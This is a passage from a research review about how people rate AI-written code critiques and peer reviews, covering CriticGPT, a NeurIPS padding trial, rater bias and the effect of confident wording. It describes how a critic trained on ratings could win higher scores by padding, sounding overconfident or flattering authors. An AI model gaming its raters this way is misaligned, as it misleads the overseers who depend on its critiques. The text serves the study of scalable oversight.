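Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its critique and could change it. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added or reworded any. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and contained fewer fake problems than CriticGPT's. The contractors contributed mainly by removing bad complaints.

The researchers could also adjust the number of complaints directly, with a search procedure. The critic first has to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, which it does in four different ways. The reward model picks the two best attempts, and the critic continues each of them in four ways, again starting with a quotation. After four rounds there are 28 critiques to choose from. The procedure selects the one with the highest value of

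predicted rating + bonus × number of highlighted passages.

Suppose a critique with two highlighted passages has a predicted rating of 2.0 and one with four has 1.5. Adding a bonus of 0.1 per passage brings the totals to 2.2 and 1.9, so the critique with two passages scores higher. A bonus of 0.4 brings them to 2.8 and 3.1, so the one with four scores higher. The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlighted passages, and used the one that averaged four for most of their results.

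Raising the bonus gives critiques a higher Elo score for comprehensiveness but a lower one for avoiding nitpicks and fake problems. CriticGPT without the search was at the cautious end of this range. Its critiques were much more precise than ChatGPT's but sometimes less comprehensive. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but never very precise. For the same comprehensiveness, people working with CriticGPT made fewer spurious complaints than the model alone at any setting.

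The researchers didn't know which point on the curve would most improve the ratings used to train AI models. Finding out would have required collecting a separate set of training data with each setting, which was too expensive. Both axes of the curve also depend on raters' judgement. If raters mistake length for comprehensiveness or overlook false complaints, the curve makes the extra complaints look more useful than they are.

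Newer models still show the trade-off. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested critics on 174 code changes, each with a known bug that developers had later fixed. GPT-5.2 found 27% of the bugs in a single pass. When the researchers had it recheck its review for missed bugs, that share rose to 33%, but the ratio of useful comments to incorrect, irrelevant or trivial ones fell from 5.11 to 1.95. An AI model sorted the comments, so the figures don't depend on human raters but may reflect that model's errors.

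Based on the published percentages, GPT-5.2 made fewer comments with the second look than in a single pass (about 1,120, down from 1,320), but more of them were useless (about 380, up from 220). The smaller GPT-5-mini made more comments in total with the second look (about 1,500, up from 910). Pressure to find every bug can therefore make a critic less accurate even if it makes fewer comments.

### Did raters reward bugs caught or volume?

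Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, even though CriticGPT made more false complaints and the instructions favored accuracy and concision. They may have thought that catching more bugs outweighed the false complaints, or they may have taken a longer list of problems as a sign of better work.

The difference between planted and detected bugs supports the view that raters rewarded critiques for catching bugs. People missed many of the planted bugs, and raters preferred the models' critiques over 80% of the time. Detected bugs were easier for people, and the preference fell to 63%. If raters had cared only about length, the preference should have been about equally strong for both kinds of bug, unless the difference in length between the models' and people's critiques also changed.

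Training on the ratings also made the critic more concise. CriticGPT without the search wrote shorter critiques than ChatGPT, and the researchers had to add the bonus to get longer ones. If the raters had simply rewarded length, training should have made the critiques longer. But contractors overrated their own gold critiques, which were short and concentrated on the planted bug, so the reward model may have learned to score short critiques higher partly because of this bias. CriticGPT also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among planted bugs, which would have shortened its critiques too.

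Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases on detected bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes this partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks and fake problems, but doesn't estimate how much either contributed.

This evidence makes it unlikely that raters responded to volume alone, but length may still have given model critiques a substantial advantage over human ones. The critics that made more complaints also caught more bugs, so raters could have preferred them for either reason. Raters' own answers don't show which reason mattered, because a long critique may get a high score for comprehensiveness just by looking thorough.

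The most informative comparisons would be between two critiques of different lengths that both caught the known bug, or between a short critique that caught it and a long one that missed it. The researchers had the ratings to make these comparisons, but they reported averages for each critic and did not release the dataset. Even these comparisons could mislead, since a longer critique may also explain the bug better. Isolating the effect of length requires varying it at random while keeping the complaints the same, as one experiment did with human-written peer reviews.

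Raters in this study also had a description of a real bug, which most people who read critiques don't have. This made it easy to mark down a long critique that missed the bug. Without a description, raters may give more weight to the number of complaints.

### Do preferred critiques lead to better decisions?

The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors reviewed "flawless" answers again without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

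The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported something, and those answers may have been worse to begin with. No one independently checked whether the problems were real. OpenAI acknowledged that contractors sometimes make mistakes after seeing a false complaint, and the 24% would include those mistakes.

Competition programming allows a stricter test because an automatic test suite can determine whether a program is correct. For each of a set of difficult problems, the researchers collected one ChatGPT solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Some of them also saw a model-written critique of each solution.

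The critiques did not significantly improve contractors' accuracy, which fell steeply as the problems got harder, with or without them. The researchers suspected that the comparison was uneven, because they had to sample ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to a problem this hard but generated only one critique of each program, and the critics couldn't spot the bugs. They also used an early critic of GPT-4's size without the search procedure, so the result doesn't show that the final CriticGPT would have failed. Still, this was the study's only direct test of whether critiques lead people to correct decisions, and no one could have predicted its result from the overall ratings.

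Later critics review code in real software projects, where programmers can act on their comments. In OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers rated comments on open-source code for correctness and importance, and found that a model trained for code review made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. Trębacz and colleagues then reported that programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Over 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, but reacting is voluntary, so this figure may mostly reflect people with strong opinions.

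Open-source developers have been less approving of AI code review. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed replies to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in open-source projects. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, accepted 36.4% and discussed the remaining 7.3%. They rejected as invalid 35.8% of the comments about whether the code works, as opposed to how easy it is to maintain. These figures cover only the comments that received a reply, about 9% of those CodeRabbit made in the projects. Developers may have fixed many other problems without replying, or ignored the comments.

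Developers' verdicts can also be wrong. In a talk about her work with colleagues, Maja Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Several times, she had thought a comment on her own old code was mistaken, and discovered only after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right.

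## Padded reviews score higher: a randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022

The ratings of CriticGPT did not show how much raters reward length in itself. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, tested this in a randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. People wrote the reviews, and each one assessed a paper submitted to the conference, so it contained a summary and some praise as well as complaints.

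### How the researchers padded the reviews

The researchers chose ten papers and picked one review of each at random. They wrote a longer version of each review by hand, taking care not to improve it. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, opened sections with a sentence restating the heading, and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as prose. The original reviews averaged 268 words and the padded ones 755.

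*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, includes the original and padded versions of two reviews. One review is about a method for training models to cope with unfamiliar data. The original introduces its second complaint with "Training efficiency." The padded version has "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency." Both versions list the same three weaknesses and two questions, but the padded one also repeats most of the abstract and ends with a summary of the review.

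The 458 raters had all worked on other papers at the conference, 334 as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviews of a batch of papers. Each rater received a paper in a field they knew and only one version of its review, chosen at random. None had seen the original review before. On average, 23 people rated each version. The raters knew the research was about how people evaluate reviews, but not that it concerned length.

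Raters gave each review an overall rating from 1 to 7. The form described a 3 as "fair", for instance a review with limited insights, a 4 as "good" but with nothing that stands out, and a 5 as "very good". Raters also marked how far they agreed with four statements, on a scale from −2 to 2:

- Understanding: the review shows an adequate understanding of the paper.
- Coverage: the review covers all the required aspects.
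- Substantiation: the review supports its judgements well.
- Constructiveness: the review gives the authors constructive feedback.

### The effect of padding

The main statistic in the trial is tau, the chance that a padded review gets a higher score than the original, with ties split evenly. To calculate it, the researchers paired every rating of a padded review with every rating of the original version of the same review:

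tau = (pairs in which the padded version scored higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose two raters give an original review a 3 and a 4, and two others give the padded version a 4 and a 5. The padded version scores higher in three of the four possible pairs and ties in one. Counting the tie as half, tau is 3.5/4, or 0.875. If padding had no effect, tau would be about 0.5.

Padding raised the average overall rating from 3.73 to 4.29, from slightly below "good" to slightly above it. The preprint's abstract describes the gap as "nearly 0.5 points", but the table of results gives 0.56. Padding also raised the scores for all four criteria:

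| Question | Scale | Tau | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 1 to 7 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Coverage | −2 to 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness | −2 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Substantiation | −2 to 2 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Understanding | −2 to 2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

The 95% interval for the overall tau runs from 0.60 to 0.69. The researchers also shuffled raters between the two versions 20,000 times, and chance alone produced so large an effect in fewer than 1 in 10,000 shuffles. The effects on the criteria remained significant after correcting for testing several questions at once.

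The trial can't establish whether more experienced raters were less susceptible to padding. The difference in means was smaller for meta-reviewers (0.39) than for reviewers (0.58), but there were only 124 meta-reviewers, and the interval for their tau runs from 0.52 to 0.71.

Coverage rose the most, by about a fifth of the scale. This may be partly due to the form's instruction to consider whether the review adequately comments on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. Reviewers had already marked each of these, and one padding technique was to restate such marks as sentences. A rater looking for the required topics would find more of them in the padded text, even though a restated mark explains nothing. The increase in substantiation is harder to justify, because repeating a judgement doesn't support it. The result for coverage also suggests that OpenAI's contractors may have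 overrated the comprehensiveness of long critiques of code.

The overall tau of 0.64 is close to CriticGPT's 62.8% win rate against people, which also counts ties as half. In Elo terms, the tau is equivalent to a lead of about 100 points, and CriticGPT's lead was 91. Length alone can therefore produce a lead of that size in some conditions. This doesn't mean that CriticGPT won because of its length, since its raters saw critiques side by side, had a description of the bug and were told to favor concise critiques.

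The trial used only ten reviews, and the researchers calculated the interval by resampling raters, not reviews, so it doesn't account for how the effect of padding might differ for other reviews. They also tested only one amount of padding, which nearly tripled the length. A few extra sentences might have no effect, and several thousand extra words might annoy raters enough to lower the score.

The raters were volunteers whose scores had no consequences. They might have been more careful if their scores had decided who won a reviewing award. They also knew the papers less well than the original reviewers or the authors, who might be less impressed by a copied abstract. An outsider may even find it convenient to have the abstract in the review, although every rater had the paper itself.

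### Authors prefer favorable reviews

The trial was part of a larger study in which 7,740 people made 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. The researchers didn't alter these reviews, so this part of the study was observational. The raters included the papers' authors, other reviewers and meta-reviewers, as well as outsiders who had not handled the papers.

Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their papers. The other groups showed no strong trend like this. Favorable reviews could have been better, so the researchers compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, rated by the same author, in which one reviewer recommended acceptance and the other rejection. The longer review in each pair could be at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter. Each review also needed ratings from at least two non-authors, and the average non-author ratings of the two reviews could differ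 by at most one point.

In the 418 pairs that met these conditions, authors rated the favorable review 1.41 points higher on average. The chance that an author scored the favorable review higher, counting ties as half, was 0.82 (reported as tau). Authors also scored the favorable review higher on every criterion. The largest difference was for substantiation, at 1.28 points on a five-point scale.

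Some of these ratings may be justified, because authors know their papers best and may notice that a negative review has misread an experiment when outsiders don't. Matching on outsiders' ratings can't rule this out. But the gap is larger than the one-point difference that the matching allowed, and outsiders would have to have missed a great many errors in negative reviews to explain all of it. Authors also had nothing to gain from their ratings, which didn't affect whether the conference accepted their papers.

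This bias is more than twice as large as the effect of padding, although the two figures come from different study designs. It matters wherever people rate criticism of their own work, such as an AI reviewer's comments on their code or paper. A critic trained on such ratings could learn to be agreeable. Goldberg and colleagues raise this concern about a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which authors rated GPT-4's reviews of their papers as more helpful than some human reviews. If GPT-4's reviews were more positive or wordier than the human ones, they could have scored higher without being better.

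### Disagreement between raters

The researchers measured disagreement by checking whether two raters who had scored the same two reviews ranked them in the same order. They left out ties, which made up 29% of pairs for the overall rating. The raters disagreed about 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had scored at random. Their agreement of about 70% was slightly below the 75% that OpenAI found when contractors ranked critiques of summaries, although the two studies may not have treated ties in the same way.

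Raters also combined the criteria differently from one another. The researchers looked for the function that best predicts the overall rating from the four criterion scores, requiring only that a higher criterion score never lower the prediction. Its predictions still differed from the actual overall ratings by about 0.45 points on average. Part of this gap may come from qualities that none of the four criteria covers, but part is probably because some raters care most about constructive advice and others about evidence.

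Some raters are also more generous than others. To estimate how much this matters, the researchers used a simple model of the score y that rater j gives to review i:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + e_ij

Here f_i is the quality of the review and b_j is the rater's leniency, which is positive for a generous rater and negative for a strict one. The noise term e_ij covers everything else that affects the rating, such as inattention or dislike of one remark. The model assumes that the three parts are normally distributed and independent, so their variances add up to the variance of the scores.

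The estimated variance of quality was 0.581. For external raters, leniency varied 0.441 times as much as quality, and noise 1.467 times as much. The share of the variance in a single rating that comes from quality is therefore

1 / (1 + 0.441 + 1.467) = 0.34.

Noise accounts for 50% of the total variance and leniency for 15%, so most of the error would remain even if every rater were equally lenient. Leniency varied most among authors, with a variance 0.780 times that of quality, so only 31% of the variance in a single author's rating comes from quality.

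An earlier analysis fitted the same kind of model to the scores that reviewers gave papers at the 2014 conference. The variance in reviewers' leniency was 0.19 times the variance in paper quality, and the variance of the noise was 1.01 times as large as that in quality, so quality accounted for about 45% of the variance in one score. Rating a review thus seems at least as error-prone as rating a paper, although the scales and years differ.

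### Averaging removes noise but not a shared bias

The usual remedy for noisy ratings is to collect more of them. If n different people rate each review, the contributions of leniency and noise to the average shrink by a factor of n, and the share of variance due to quality becomes

1 / (1 + 1.908/n),

where 1.908 is the sum of 0.441 and 1.467. This gives 61% for three raters and 72% for five.

A preference for length that raters share does not shrink, and the model can't detect it. The term f_i, labeled objective quality, is in practice whatever different raters' scores for a review have in common, including any bias they share.

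Averaging even makes the bias more decisive. Suppose padding adds 0.56 points to every rating, and n people rate the original review while another n rate the padded version. The difference between the two averages then has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 2 × 0.581 × 1.908/n. From this one can calculate how often the padded version comes out ahead:

| Raters per version | Share of variance due to quality | Chance that the padded version gets the higher average |
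|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 65% |
| 3 | 61% | 74% |
| 5 | 72% | 80% |

The model's 65% for single raters is close to the 64% observed in the trial. The researchers fitted the model to the other ratings, not to the trial, so this match suggests that the model is reasonable here. Noise often hides the advantage of padding when each version has one rater, but the padded version wins four times out of five when each has five raters.

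In the model, the standard deviation of quality is the square root of 0.581, or about 0.76 points, so padding raises a review's score by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. With enough raters, a padded review of median quality would score about the same as an unpadded one at the 77th percentile.

Researchers could try to correct for length by comparing only ratings of equally long reviews, but this would also remove the credit that longer reviews deserve for containing more. Randomized padding is useful because researchers can't tell from ordinary ratings how much of the reward for length is deserved.

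### When longer reviews really are better

In ordinary peer review, length often goes with quality. Maddi and Miotti (2023), in *On the peer review reports*, analyzed journal reviewers' reports on about 58,000 publications. In eight of their nine statistical models, publications with longer reports later received more citations, after adjusting for factors such as the journal's prominence, the field and the year. In the four models of raw citation counts, a report twice as long was associated with roughly 3% to 19% more citations. Below 200 words, length was not associated with citations.

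Maddi and Miotti interpret this as evidence that thorough reviews improve papers. But reviewers may also write more about papers that interest them, and those papers may be cited more anyway. The data came from reviewers who chose to record their work on a website, and covered only papers that journals had accepted. Maddi described a later version of the study in *The best peer review reports are at least 947 words* (LSE Impact Blog, 2024). Even if the best reports are now at least that long, a journal that rewarded reviewers for reaching 947 words would soon receive padded reports.

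Some evidence suggests that raters also notice substance. Goldberg and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which Callaham and colleagues wrote a fictitious manuscript with known flaws and had reviewers assess it. Editors' ratings of the reviews correlated somewhat with the number of flaws each reviewer reported. This doesn't conflict with the trial, because raters can reward both real complaints and filler.

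*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak et al., 2026) used length as one of six automatic measures of the quality of reviews at AI conferences. The others included the number of separate points, the number of requests and how often the review referred to specific parts of the paper. The average of the six correlated at 0.5 to 0.8 with the ratings of three experts. One of the highest-scoring reviews was ten pages long, and the reviewed paper's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship. But Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that padding can inflate a measure of length just as it fools people, and they counted separate points partly for that reason.

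Longer reviews by humans probably tend to be better because writing takes effort. Someone who has spent a day on a paper usually has more to say than someone who skimmed it. An AI model can add 500 words in seconds, so the length of its critique is much weaker evidence of care. Extra length can still be useful if it consists of new complaints, as it often did with CriticGPT, but then a rater should assess the complaints themselves.

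### Would padding help an AI critic?

Padding raised the scores even though the raters in the trial were experts who had the paper in front of them. It would probably have done the same if an AI model had written the same reviews without the raters knowing. Contractors who rate critiques for AI companies may know less about the work being critiqued and have less time to check whether a long critique contains anything new. Longer explanations can also increase people's trust in an AI model's answers.

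Other differences could make the effect smaller. OpenAI's contractors compared four critiques of the same program and rated how concise each one was, which would have made filler easier to notice and penalize. Readers may also have become less patient with wordy AI text since 2022. At AAAI-26, a conference which tried out AI-written reviews, people complained about the reviews' length. Models are also more likely to pad critiques with explanations, examples and minor complaints, some of which are useful, than to copy abstracts.

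More recent studies of human raters have looked at answers rather than critiques, with mixed results. *The Unreliable Judges*, a preprint from June 2026, compared 71 human experts with six AI models as raters of free-text answers. The AI models gave higher scores to longer answers and to those with more varied vocabulary, while the human experts did not. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the questions, only the long ones kept their high scores from the AI models.

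This is the best evidence that experts can ignore length, but a correlation of zero doesn't prove it. If the longer answers also contained more errors, raters could have rewarded length and penalized errors about equally. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a slight preference for length among six clinicians who rated answers to questions from health workers in Rwanda. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by 20% with the clinicians and by 11% to 238% with five AI models. The longer answers may have left out less and so deserved their higher scores.

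*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which computer science graduate students compared 250 answers with versions that an AI model had reworded to change their length but not their content. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equal quality, the reworded answers averaged 2.94. This could mean that padding doesn't sway people when they can compare both versions. However, the longer versions added only a few phrases, far less padding than at NeurIPS. The researchers also produced shortened versions for the length test, and if the 250 pairs included both kinds, a preference for longer answers could have canceled out in the average.

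AI models can't replace human raters on this question, because their responses to length differ so much. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of the five models tested preferred padded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports very little length bias in any of the models it covers, but it used only one set of instructions for comparing two answers. Even if length doesn't raise a critic's scores from an AI judge, it could still raise its scores from people.

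None of the 2025 and 2026 studies identified here varies the length of AI-written critiques while keeping the complaints the same. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, since a model could write the different versions. It would be most informative if it used code with known bugs and three versions of each critique: a plain one, one padded with repetition, and one lengthened to match the padded version by adding nitpicks. If raters scored both longer versions above the plain one, comparing the scores would show how much of their preference comes from length and how much from the number of complaints. Showing some raters one version and others all three would also test whether side-by-side comparison removes the bias.

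## Confident and harsh wording: experiments on tone

A critique can point out the same flaw in different tones. It can say that a function may be dividing by the wrong number, that it clearly is, or that only a careless programmer would have written it that way. A rater judging correctness should give all three versions the same mark. Most of the evidence on whether raters do this comes from ratings of AI answers or of human critics, not of AI-written critiques.

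Confidence and harshness can vary separately, since a critic can be scathing about a flaw it isn't sure exists. Harshness also differs from severity, which concerns the flaw's consequences. "This bug will erase customer records" claims a severe consequence that someone can test, while "this is sloppy" expresses scorn without naming a consequence.

If a critic is right more often when it sounds sure, raters who can't check its complaints should give more weight to the confident ones. Confident wording misleads raters when confident complaints are no more likely to be right than the others.

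### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of AI answers with hidden instructions. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. The four instructions were to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew the topic very well; to respond cautiously, as if they were unfamiliar with it; to use simple words, as if for a child; and to use complex language and technical terms. The models wrote 1,500 answers in total, including some without any of these instructions.

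Crowdworkers who couldn't see the instructions marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error, including factual errors. A second group gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The researchers themselves checked a subset of the answers to estimate the true error rates.

| Instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
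|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors 57% as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only 9% as often in assertive ones. The assertive answers seemed the most accurate to crowdworkers and the least accurate to the researchers.

The researchers' percentages match very small counts of errors: 6 in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. With those counts, the gap between crowdworkers and researchers is a little over two standard errors larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size is not. The researchers also acknowledged that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

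The instructions affected length and refusals as well as tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Models also refused to answer 24% of the time when told to be cautious, up from 3.5%, and the table excludes those refusals. The experiment shows that raters missed more errors in assertive text, but wording may not account for all of the difference.

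Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but probably did little checking. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that the median worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in each pair. A contractor who spends longer on a critique may be harder to fool.

Complex language had less effect on judgements of accuracy. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. But crowdworkers overlooked repetition in complex answers, reporting it in 3.2% of them, while the researchers found it in 15.2%.

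Asking raters separately about correctness may not prevent this bias. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the form told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad general impression seems to have affected their answers to a specific question. Similarly, a confident critique could make a good general impression that leads raters to report fewer of its false complaints.

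Quality scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Raters may have preferred assertive answers, or they may have seen good answers as more assertive. If they rewarded assertiveness, training on their scores would teach models to sound more confident than they should.

### Stated uncertainty, long explanations and trust

A model often has some information about whether its answer is right, but its wording may not convey it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap in experiments with 301 people and three models that are now obsolete. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to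 possible answers.

One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, and generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

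In a second experiment, the researchers had the model write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, in a long explanation, a short one or a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People trusted the answer less at each lower level of stated confidence. The researchers had spread the wordings evenly across questions, so "I am sure" did not indicate that the model was actually confident. Participants could not have known this, and it was reasonable for them to believe the stated confidence.

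Only the bare statements isolate the effect of tone, because in the longer versions the model's reasons changed too. For example, the model correctly answered "velocity" in every version when asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. But when told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which makes no sense for carts that are stuck together. Some of the loss of trust may have come from reasons like this.

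People were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, compared with 9 for the bare statements. This resembles the effect of padding on peer reviews, except that the extra words here were meant to justify the answer.

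The researchers then simulated a more honest model by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on questions where it was low. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the answers were right, and people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

The same approach could make critiques more useful. Suppose a critic makes 100 complaints. It is 90% sure of 50 of them and 50% sure of the rest, and it is right that often. If it words them all confidently and the reader believes every one, the reader accepts 30 false complaints. If it hedges the doubtful 50 and the reader accepts only the others, the reader accepts 5 false complaints. The reader could then spend the available time checking the hedged complaints, since 25 of them identify real flaws. However,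 if raters mark hedged complaints down, the honest critic will score lower than one that always sounds sure.

Honest wording did not make participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they didn't know enough to improve on the model's answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Similarly, a rater may recognize from a complaint's wording that it is doubtful but still be unable to tell whether the flaw exists.

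Evidence from ordinary conversations suggests that some kinds of caution lower ratings only a little. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 29,347 AI answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Each person had first scored how important various qualities were to them, and giving factual, informative answers averaged 89 out of 100.

The researchers compared answers to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote them and for other features of the text. Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey of priorities hadn't asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on average. People also saw longer answers as more factual and informative. The density of numbers and names, which the researchers used as a rough sign of informative text, had almost no association with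 how factual and informative people thought an answer was.

Chen and colleagues found that phrases expressing caution were associated with almost no difference in ratings (0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.16). This is compatible with the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which tested doubt about a specific answer ("I am not sure that the answer is [A]") rather than general caveats. Chen and colleagues also used existing data, where cautious answers may have differed in other ways. A critic might therefore lose no points for adding a general caveat to its critique but lose points for admitting doubt about a particular bug.

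### Are harsh critics more impressive?

The best-known evidence on harshness is Teresa Amabile's "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983), a pair of studies on how people perceive book reviewers. In an account by the journalist Clive Thompson, which Hot Air's *A sad fact of life* (2014) and The Dish (2014) both excerpt, Amabile took extracts from two *New York Times* reviews by the same reviewer, removed the name, and edited the wording to make a positive and a negative version of each. She showed the extracts to 55 students, who considered the negative reviewer more intelligent and competent, but also crueler and less warm.

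Amabile also used extracts from real positive and negative reviews. According to her abstract, reprinted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, negative reviewers seemed more intelligent and expert than positive ones, even when independent judges had rated the positive review's content as better and more forceful.

Amabile's study is weaker evidence about critiques than it first appears. She compared criticism with praise, but all critiques criticize, so the relevant comparison is between mild and harsh versions of the same complaint. Her students also judged the reviewer rather than the review, and a rater could think a harsh critic clever but still find the critique unhelpful.

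Later experiments with consumer reviews suggest the opposite. In *Are Critics More Credible?*, Kim and Goodman (2023) ran twelve studies in which people judged the credibility of a product or service reviewer. The studies tested an idea closely related to Amabile's but did not repeat her design. In the first, 347 students gave a reviewer who rated a blender one star an average credibility score of 3.60, compared with 4.31 for one who rated it five stars. Most of the other studies had similar results.

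Their explanation is that shoppers expect praise, and a reviewer who violates this expectation loses credibility. In one study, people judged reviews of things that usually get good reviews, such as chocolates and batteries, and of things that usually get bad ones, such as public parking and the vehicle licensing office:

| What people expected | Credibility of the negative reviewer | Credibility of the positive reviewer |
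|---|---|---|
| Good reviews | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Bad reviews | 4.21 | 4.24 |

The penalty for negativity nearly disappeared when people expected bad reviews. Raters expect a critique to find fault, so an AI critic probably doesn't lose credibility just for being negative. But negative reviewers didn't gain credibility over positive ones in this condition either, so these results don't support the idea that harsh critics generally seem more credible. Book reviewers may differ from blender reviewers because they have a reputation for expertise to protect, or the students in the 1980s may have had different expectations.

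The effect of harshness probably also depends on whose work is critiqued, as the NeurIPS authors' preference for favorable reviews suggests. A contractor rating a critique of ChatGPT's code has no pride at stake, so a scathing tone may impress them more than it would impress a programmer reading about their own code.

### Calibration only helps if someone exposes the error

In experiments with fictional trials, the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that an error damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about the mistaken detail. After an error, a hesitant witness can be more credible than a confident one. People therefore seem to care whether a source's confidence matches its accuracy, once they can compare the two. If so, a critic that always sounds sure should eventually lose its advantage.

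Raters of critiques rarely get that chance. A rater who believes the false complaint about the loop in the shop example will give the critique a high score, and won't discover the mistake unless they test the code or someone tells them. Even a rater who catches the mistake can't hold it against the critic next time if the form hides who wrote each critique, as OpenAI's did in the CriticGPT study. At most, they can become more suspicious of the other complaints in the same critique.

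A reference flaw provides only part of the correction, because it doesn't show whether the critic's other complaints are true. When ratings are used to train the critic, it is rewarded for confident wording immediately, but evidence of an error may not emerge until months later, if ever.

Recent results on AI assistance show how often people may fail to catch errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge 3,957 items, such as whether a plan for an AI agent was safe. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short rationale. For each item, the researchers used the most common verdict among three raters.

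| Items | Correct without assistance | Correct with candidate answers and rationales |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong when tested alone | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Unsafe plans for agents | 89.7% | 81.2% |

On items that Sonnet got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with assistance. This gain nearly canceled out the loss on items Sonnet got wrong, so overall accuracy doesn't show how much less often people caught the model's errors.

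The pattern is consistent with raters abandoning correct verdicts because of the rationales, but different people worked with and without assistance, so the figures can't show whether any individual rater did this. The researchers could not establish that raters had been assigned at random, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. Sonnet's answer when tested alone may also have differed from the candidates that raters saw.

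Raters deferred to the model even though Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence in each to prevent this. On a test of detecting deception by AI models, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one 11% of the time. Picking at random from three would have given 33%. The wrong rationales may have been more convincing, or people may have tended to make the same mistakes as the model. The researchers didn't vary the tone of the rationales, so the study can't show whether confident wording contributed.

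### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described here varies only the confidence or harshness of a model-written critique. Based on the evidence on AI answers, confident wording probably makes people more likely to accept a false complaint, especially when checking it takes effort. It is much less clear whether harsh wording has the same effect.

An experiment on this would need complaints already known to be true or false, each written in several tones. The shop example could supply one of each:

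| Tone | Real flaw | Nonexistent flaw |
|---|---|---|
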